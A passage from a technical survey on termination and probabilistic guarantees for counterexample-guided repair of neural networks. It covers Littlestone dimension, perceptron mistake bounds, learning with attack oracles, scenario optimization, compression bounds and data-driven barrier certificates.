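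Averaging the networks' outputs works if the loss is convex in the output. The average is a single larger network containing all T networks side by side. A verifier could check it, but a combination of 50 ACAS Xu networks would have 15,000 hidden neurons instead of 300. Convexity also excludes rules that allow separate alternatives. If the output must be at least 1 or at most −1, two networks that output 1 and −1 are both correct, but their average, 0, violates the rule.

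Chen and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with T = 50, using four sets of four types of image corruption. The average loss on the worst corruption was between 1.25 and 1.31 for networks drawn at random from the mixture, and between 0.19 and 0.34 when the networks' outputs were averaged. The theorem doesn't directly cover these results because the loss they used can exceed 1. They also proved that finding a single solution with a comparable guarantee is NP-hard in general, even with an exact solver for every weighting.

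### Littlestone dimension

Unlike regret, which measures the size of violations, a mistake bound limits the number of counterexamples. In each round, a learner trying to find an unknown labeling from a given class proposes a classifier and receives an input that the classifier labels wrongly, together with the correct label. The Littlestone dimension of the class is the number of counterexamples that the best possible learner needs in the worst case.

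The formal definition uses a tree of inputs, in which the label given to one input determines which input comes next. Take classifiers on a line that assign label 1 to every x at or above a threshold t and label 0 to the rest. The following tree starts at x = 1/2:

| Label at 1/2 | Next input | Label there | A threshold that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.6 |
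| 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 0.8 |

Each path through this tree of depth two has a threshold that fits it, so the dimension is at least two. In general, the Littlestone dimension d is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which each path has a classifier in the class that fits it.

A verifier can force d mistakes by going down the tree and declaring the learner's label wrong at each input. Nick Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more than d. For each input x, it groups the classifiers still possible by the label they give x, then predicts the label of the group with the larger dimension. The two groups cannot both have dimension d, because placing x above their two trees would give a tree of depth d + 1. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one. *Bounds in Query Learning* (2019) thus gives a limit of d + 1 proposals, including the final correct one.

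For thresholds on a line, the tree can continue forever, since any interval between two thresholds can be split again. The dimension is infinite, so no learner has a fixed limit on the number of counterexamples it may need. The same repeated splitting allowed an early-exit verifier to raise a weight towards 1/2 in ever smaller steps.

If the thresholds are limited to 2²⁰ equally spaced values, the dimension is 20. A learner that always proposes the middle of the remaining range needs at most 20 counterexamples. One that always proposes the smallest remaining threshold, much as retraining with J = |θ| did, may need about a million. The learner's choice of weights can therefore matter as much as the verifier's choice of counterexample.

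The dimension of a finite class is at most the base-2 logarithm of its size, so it is at most 427,200 for the 2⁴²⁷²⁰⁰ possible ACAS Xu networks counted earlier. However, the Standard Optimal Algorithm chooses each label separately, so its proposal may not be a network of the required shape. Computing one label would also mean examining far too many networks to be practical. The theory also assumes that each input has a single correct label, whereas many safety rules allow several outputs.

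*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that must propose classifiers from within the class, as a repair loop with a fixed network shape does. Suppose each classifier in the class assigns label 1 to exactly one of n inputs. The dimension is 1, but a verifier can force n − 1 counterexamples by always returning the input that the proposal labels 1, which rules out only that proposal. A learner free to propose any function could start with label 0 everywhere, and the first counterexample would identify the correct classifier.

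Random counterexamples also help. A wrong proposal and the correct classifier differ at exactly two inputs, so choosing between them at random reveals the correct classifier half the time. Braverman and colleagues prove that for every finite class, a learner that proposes only classifiers from the class needs an expected number of rounds proportional to d if the choice of counterexample is symmetric. A symmetric choice depends on the pair of classifiers but not on which one is the proposal. Random choice and search in a fixed order are both symmetric.

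An optimal verifier generally doesn't qualify, because it chooses counterexamples by the size of the current network's violation. The learner must also know how the verifier chooses counterexamples and solve a game over the remaining classifiers, which is impractical for networks. For infinite classes, no such bound holds for every target, even when d = 1. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) recovers a bound of about d for countable classes by also averaging over randomly chosen targets.

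### The perceptron bound

A margin gives a finite bound for linear classifiers, and the learner that achieves it is very simple. The perceptron, a learning rule from 1958, labels an input x with the sign of w · x. When it makes a mistake on an input with correct label y, which is 1 or −1, it replaces w with w + yx. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (2013) credits the theorem about it to Novikoff (1962). Suppose that no input is longer than R and that some vector w* of length 1 satisfies y(w* · x) ≥ γ for every input. The perceptron then makes at most

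(R/γ)²

corrections. For R = 1 and γ = 0.1, this is 100, whether there are two weights or two million. The proof, starting from w = 0, compares two estimates after k corrections:

1. Each correction raises w · w* by at least γ, so w · w* is at least kγ.
2. Each correction raises the squared length of w by at most R², because w · x had the wrong sign or was zero. The length of w is therefore at most R√k.
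3. Since w* has length 1, w · w* cannot exceed the length of w. So kγ ≤ R√k, which gives k ≤ (R/γ)².

The counterexamples can be of any size, so an early-exit verifier is enough. The perceptron also does not need to store them. The result is consistent with the infinite Littlestone dimension of thresholds because the margin excludes inputs arbitrarily close to the boundary. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) uses the same fact to show that linear classifiers have Littlestone dimension at most on the order of R²/γ² on inputs with margin γ.

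Last-layer repair with a linear rule has the required form. Each input x contributes a linear constraint a(x) · w ≥ c(x) on the last layer's weights w, where the vector a(x) comes from the frozen hidden layers. Repair normally starts from trained weights w₀ rather than zero, but nearly the same proof works. Suppose some w* satisfies every constraint by a margin δ, and let each correction add (δ/R²)·a(x) to w, where R is the greatest length of a(x). The squared distance from w to w* then falls by more than δ²/R² each time, so the loop stops after at most

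(R‖w₀ − w*‖/δ)²

corrections. The fewer changes the original network needs, the smaller this bound is. The final weights are closer to w* than the original ones were, though they are not necessarily the smallest repair.

The perceptron bound can be smaller than the cutting-plane bound for barrier functions, which was 30 million times a constant for 55 weights and a valid ball of radius 0.01. If all these weights lie between −1 and 1 and each constraint vector is scaled to length 1, the perceptron needs at most 55/0.01² = 550,000 corrections. Both bounds are worst-case, so the method with the smaller bound may not be faster in practice.

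When repair changes the hidden layers, a(x) also changes, and a step that corrects one input may not move the weights closer to a correct network. In the earlier ReLU(vx) example, a gradient correction at x = 1 changes nothing when v = −1, although v = 2 would satisfy the rule there by a margin of 1. A margin on the outputs is therefore not enough to extend the perceptron proof to a full network.

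### Learning with an attack oracle

The results so far count the corrections needed for a fixed specification. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, also ask whether the resulting classifier is robust on new examples. Their learner has labeled training examples. It does not know which perturbations are allowed, but it can call a perfect attack oracle. Given a classifier and an example, the oracle either returns an allowed perturbation that the classifier labels wrongly or confirms that there is none. For a neural network, this oracle is a complete verifier applied to one image at a time.

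Their simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, is a repair loop:

1. Start with any online learner that has a mistake bound, such as the perceptron.
2. Go through the training examples and call the oracle on each.
3. Whenever the oracle returns a perturbation, give it to the learner with the original example's label, and continue with the updated classifier.
4. Stop after a full pass in which the oracle finds nothing.

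If some classifier in the class is robust on all examples, the loop makes at most d corrections with the Standard Optimal Algorithm. With the perceptron and a margin that holds for every perturbed input, the limit could be 100 corrections, and the loop would end within 101 passes over 1,000 training examples, or 101,000 oracle calls. The final classifier is robust on every training example. If the training set has on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the classifier also fails on at most a fraction ε of new examples.

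Montasser and colleagues also proved that a class is learnable with such an oracle exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. For n thresholds, any learner needs on the order of log₂ n oracle calls, even if it knows the distribution of the examples. A more elaborate algorithm needs fewer examples when the VC dimension is small, but the number of oracle calls it makes can grow exponentially with that dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, which is 1 for thresholds.

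If the learner updates after every successful attack and some classifier in the class is robust, even an imperfect attacker such as PGD can succeed at most d times, because each success counts as a mistake under the mistake bound. As with any falsifier, such an attacker's failure to find another counterexample does not prove that the classifier is robust.

More recent work has reduced the number of examples required. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to constant factors, when the allowed perturbations are known. For unknown perturbations, *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) describes results that rely on a perfect attack oracle and extra structure, such as nested perturbation sets. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*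 (2026) still lists finding algorithms that are efficient in both examples and oracle calls as a challenge for the field.

The training step can also be the bottleneck. *An Exponential Deterministic–Randomized Gap in ERM-Oracle Complexity for Thresholds* (2026) considers a learner that does not know the order of the inputs and can find suitable thresholds only by calling a training oracle. In the worst case, any deterministic learner makes a total of about T mistakes and training calls over T rounds. A randomized learner makes only on the order of log T of each, so randomizing retraining can reduce the worst-case total exponentially.

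## Sampled constraints: stopping with a probability guarantee

A repair loop is much easier to stop if the network is allowed to fail on a small fraction of inputs. Such a loop draws N inputs at random, repairs the network on those it gets wrong, and then bounds the probability of failure on a new random input. Because the sample is finite, the counting argument from program synthesis applies again. If retraining corrects every stored input, the loop ends after at most N counterexamples. The hard part is finding a valid bound.

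### A theorem for convex problems

Control engineers call this method scenario optimization. The violation probability of a set of weights is the probability that an input from a chosen distribution breaks the rule. Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved the central theorem in 2008, and Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013), in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*, restate it. The theorem assumes that J and every constraint are convex in the weights, that the samples are independent draws from one distribution, and that the sampled problem always has exactly one solution. For n weights, suppose that

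Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, where i runs from 0 to n − 1.

Then, with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the samples, the solution's violation probability is at most ε.

The earlier model θ − x shows where the formula comes from. Its inputs range from 0 to 1, its output must not be negative, and J = |θ|. Retraining on N uniform samples sets θ to the largest sample, so the violation probability is 1 − θ. This exceeds ε only if every sample lies below 1 − ε, which has probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, the formula's value for n = 1. With 1,375 samples, the chance that the violation probability exceeds 1% is about one in a million.

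The resulting model still violates the full specification, because the correct weight is 1 and a random draw almost surely never includes x = 1. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues use a mirror image of this example to show that the sampled solution can violate the full specification however large N is.

More weights require more samples, because up to n samples can determine the solution of a convex problem. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, derive an explicit number that is always enough:

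N ≥ (1/ε) · (n − 1 + ln(1/β) + √(2(n − 1) ln(1/β))).

| Weights n | Samples for ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,382 |
| 10 | 3,859 |
| 55 | 10,645 |
| 13,305 | about 1.39 million |

For large n, each extra weight adds roughly 1/ε samples, or about 100 here. The theorem covers last-layer repair with a linear rule and a convex J. It does not cover the last row, which is included only for scale, because changing all 13,305 weights of an ACAS Xu network is not a convex problem.

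### Why the theorem does not cover trained networks

The V-shaped network |x − t| + c shows how wrong the formula can be without convexity. Suppose we draw 1,000 uniform inputs from [0, 1] and require the output to be non-negative at each. As before, retraining usually puts the kink in the middle of the widest gap, which makes the output negative throughout that gap. For two weights, the convex formula would give a chance of less than 0.5% that the violation probability exceeds 0.75%. The real chance is about 40%, because 1,000 random points often leave a gap that wide. The result depends on many samples besides the two at the ends of the gap, because removing one of the others could open a wider gap elsewhere.

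Counting the possible networks gives a bound that doesn't need convexity. A network with a violation probability above ε is correct on all N samples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. If there are K possible networks, the chance that at least one such network passes is at most K(1 − ε)ᴺ. An ACAS Xu network with 13,305 weights of 32 bits each has 2⁴²⁵⁷⁶⁰ possible versions, so keeping this chance below β = 10⁻⁶ with ε = 1% requires about 29 million samples. The same kind of count gave a limit on repair rounds that was too large to be useful, but the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of K.

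The theorem's other main assumption is that the inputs are drawn independently. Counterexamples from a verifier do not satisfy it, because the exchange method picks each input where the current weights violate the constraint most. A loop could store thousands of counterexamples from one small region of the input set and still return a network that fails on most of the rest.

### Testing on fresh samples

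Both problems disappear if we test the finished network on random inputs not used in its repair. If the violation probability were ε or more, the network would pass all M tests with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴹ. For M = 10,000 and ε = 0.14%, this is less than one in a million. So if the network passes all 10,000 tests, we can conclude with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ that the violation probability is below 0.14%. This guarantee does not depend on the number of weights or on how the loop chose its counterexamples.

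The test can also allow failures. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula, in which the bound after k failures is the ε at which the probability of k or fewer failures equals β. With one failure in 10,000, the bound rises from 0.14% to 0.17%.

Fresh samples are very easy to get when a computer can generate inputs from a specification. But if each sample comes from a recorded flight or a patient, keeping 10,000 of them out of training may make the network worse.

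### Testing again after every repair

If the test finds a failure and the network is repaired on that input, repeating the test with the same samples invalidates the bound.

In the V-shaped network, such a loop usually ends with the kink in the widest gap between the 10,000 test inputs. The chance that some gap is wider than 0.14% is about 1%, so the risk of a wrong guarantee is roughly 10,000 times the test's nominal one in a million. Larger networks can do much worse, because a wide enough network can learn the correct outputs for all 10,000 test inputs and be wrong almost everywhere else.

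Drawing new samples in every round solves this problem, but the chance of error accumulates over the rounds. If each test has a one-in-a-million chance of passing a bad network, 1,000 tests together have a chance of up to one in a thousand. Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues (2013), in *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty*, correct for this by using more samples in each test. For ε = 1%, β = 10⁻⁶ and at most 1,000 rounds, their formula requires 2,073 samples in the first test and 2,142 in the last, compared with 1,375 for a single test. Their algorithm accepts the candidate in round 1,000 without a test because the convex theorem already covers it, but a loop that repairs a whole network has to test that candidate too.

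The number of rounds need not have a limit. We can allow round k an error probability of 6β/(π²k²), since these probabilities add up to β over infinitely many rounds. The test in round k then needs

ln(π²k²/(6β)) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

samples. For the same ε and β, this is 1,425 in the first round and 2,799 in the thousandth. With this correction, the loop could even reuse one growing test set, provided that it learned only that a test had failed and not which inputs caused the failure.

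Replacing the verifier with such a test makes the moving-kink loop stop. After 4,097 counterexamples, its network is wrong only on a gap of width 1/4,096. With ε = 0.14%, each test at this stage uses about 22,000 samples and has about a 0.45% chance of passing. The loop will therefore most likely stop before the 5,000th counterexample, although a verifier would still find a violation.

### Bounds from the samples the loop used

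A newer theory gives a bound without a separate test set. A compression set is a part of the training data that would produce the same result on its own. In *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, Campi and Garatti (2023) bound the violation probability using only the total number of samples N and the size k of this set. With probability at least 1 − β, it is at most the solution ε of

(β/N) · Σ [C(m, k)/C(N, k)] · (1 − ε)⁻⁽ᴺ⁻ᵐ⁾ = 1, where m runs from k to N − 1.

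The number of weights does not appear in the guarantee, and the problem need not be convex. The theorem requires a property called preference, which means that removing samples outside the compression set does not change the set the method selects. It also requires that adding any new sample on which the result fails would change the compression set.

Many training methods lack these properties, but Pick-to-Learn, the method of Paccagnan and colleagues, adds them to any training algorithm by placing it in a repair loop:

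1. Draw N samples and start with an initial network and an empty list.
2. Among the samples not on the list, find the one that violates the rule most. If none violates it, stop.
3. Add this sample to the list, retrain on the list and go back to step 2.

This is the ordinary repair loop, except that it searches through the samples instead of using an optimal verifier. Preference holds because removing a sample the loop never selected leaves every round unchanged. The loop stops after at most N rounds, even if retraining fails, because each round moves one sample to the list. The bound also remains valid if the final network is wrong on some listed samples.

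The moving-kink loop needed 9, 65 and 513 counterexamples for its three margins. If a Pick-to-Learn run used that many of 10,000 samples, the bounds for β = 10⁻⁶ would be as follows:

| Samples on the list | Share of all samples | Bound on the violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.17% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 0.37% |
| 65 | 0.65% | 1.2% |
| 513 | 5.13% | 6.5% |

A loop that needs few counterexamples therefore stops earlier and has a better guarantee. In the first row, the initial network passes every sample. The bound there is slightly worse than the 0.14% from a fresh test because the compression theorem has to hold for every possible list size.

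Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026) proved in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* that, if preference is the only assumption, any bound that is lower than the 2023 bound for some values of k must be higher for others. Garatti and Campi (2026) found such a bound in *Learning by Compression*. For any fixed β, it exceeds k/N by at most a constant times 1/√N, whereas the largest excess of the 2023 bound shrinks as √(ln N/N). Estimates of a fixed network's failure rate also converge as 1/√N, so learning from the samples does not slow convergence.

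### A training algorithm that collects its own compression set

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, apply compression to neural certificates, such as barrier functions, for systems whose equations are unknown. Their data are N trajectories from random starting states. Some conditions on the certificate concern only known regions, such as its sign on the unsafe states. Gradient descent first trains the network until the loss for these conditions is zero. The main algorithm then reduces the worst loss over the trajectories and builds a compression set C, which starts empty:

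1. Find all trajectories whose loss is at least as large as the worst loss in C, and compute their gradients with respect to the weights.
2. Compare these gradients with the gradient for the worst trajectory in C. If one of them is at an angle of 90 degrees or more to it, take a step that lowers the loss on that trajectory and add the trajectory to C.
3. Otherwise, take a step that lowers the loss on the worst trajectory in C.
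4. Record the lowest worst-case loss so far. Stop if it has improved by no more than a tolerance η, and otherwise go back to step 1.

The recorded loss never rises and cannot fall below its minimum, so its improvements must eventually become smaller than η, at which point the algorithm stops. If the loss starts at 1 and cannot go below zero, η = 0.001 allows about 1,000 iterations. This termination proof does not cover the first phase of training, which Rickard and colleagues assume succeeds. They also note that the algorithm may stop before it reaches even a local optimum, possibly with a certificate that fails on some training trajectories.

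In that case, an outer loop removes the trajectories in C from the data, adds them to a running compression set and trains again on the rest. The loop stops when the certificate is correct on all remaining trajectories. Each pass that selects at least one trajectory shrinks the data, so there can be at most N such passes. However, every removal weakens the final bound.

To show that C is a compression set, Rickard and colleagues argue that a rerun on C alone would take the same steps, because only trajectories in C determine a step. However, the stopping test uses the worst loss over all trajectories, so the rerun could stop at a different iteration. They do not address this in the published proof. Using a fixed number of iterations would avoid the problem.

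The experiments used 1,000 trajectories and β = 10⁻⁵, and the results were averaged over five runs. They compared the certificate bounds with a direct test, which counts the trajectories that break the rule and produces no certificate.

| Property | Certificate bound | Time | Direct-test bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 2.6% | 15,915 s | 1.1% | 2.5 s |
| Stay safe | 4.4% | 7,490 s | 1.1% | 6.0 s |
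| Reach a goal and stay safe | 3.5% | 14,924 s | 1.1% | 6.0 s |
| Stay safe, eight state variables | 1.9% | 0.28 s | 1.1% | 2.3 s |
| Stay safe, some trajectories unsafe | 38.7% | 32,360 s | 3.8% | 4.4 s |

The 4.4% bound corresponds to a compression set of about 15 trajectories, and the 38.7% bound to one of about 300. In the last row, only about 1.3% of new trajectories were unsafe, so the certificate bound is very loose. The outer loop had removed many trajectories to make the remaining ones fit.

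The direct test gave a better bound in every row and was faster in all but one. A certificate may still be worth the extra time, for example as a step towards designing a controller. But if new trajectories are easy to obtain, testing the finished certificate on 1,000 of them without a failure would also give a bound of 1.1%. Compression is most useful when data are too scarce to set some aside for testing.

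### From most inputs to all inputs

All these guarantees depend on the distribution of the samples. If some inputs are up to 100 times as common in use as in the test, a bound of 0.14% becomes 14%. Even with the right distribution, 0.14% may be far too high, because a controller that makes one decision per second could fail about five times an hour. Rare faults are also likely to go unnoticed, because 10,000 samples have only a 1% chance of hitting a fault that affects one input in a million. An attacker who finds such a fault can trigger it every time, so the bound gives no protection against adversarial inputs.

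A Lipschitz constant can turn the probability bound into a statement about every input. Suppose the inputs fill a box with m sides of length 1, and moving each coordinate by at most r changes the satisfaction function by at most Lr. The test requires a margin δ at every sample. If the network broke the rule at any point, it would miss the margin at all inputs within δ/L of that point. A uniform sample lands in this region with probability at least (δ/L)ᵐ, even if the point is in a corner of the box. So if the test bounds the probability of missing the margin below this value, it shows that the network satisfies the rule on the whole box, with the same confidence as the test.

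The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues found for a similar bound on the optimal value of J. With L/δ = 20 and β = 10⁻⁶, five inputs need about 44 million samples, and an image of 784 pixels about 10¹⁰²¹. If we can choose the inputs, a regular grid is better than random sampling. For the five inputs, a grid of 100,000 points covers the box densely enough for the margin at those points to prove the rule with certainty.

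Random samples remain useful for unknown systems that engineers can only observe. Rickard and colleagues compared their method with a 2023 method by Ameneh Nejati and colleagues, which uses Lipschitz constants to prove safety from every starting state. For an electric motor with two state variables, Nejati's method needed 257,149 samples and 749 seconds for 99% confidence. Rickard and colleagues bounded the risk at 1% with the same confidence, using 1,000 samples and 0.9 seconds. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) reports that Nejati's method needed the same number of samples for a jet engine model as for the motor, and took 5,123 seconds.

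With four state variables, a guarantee for every starting state was infeasible. Rickard and colleagues calculated that even 10¹⁹ samples would give Nejati's method a confidence of only about 10⁻³⁰. Their own method used 1,000 samples to bound the risk at 2%, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁵.
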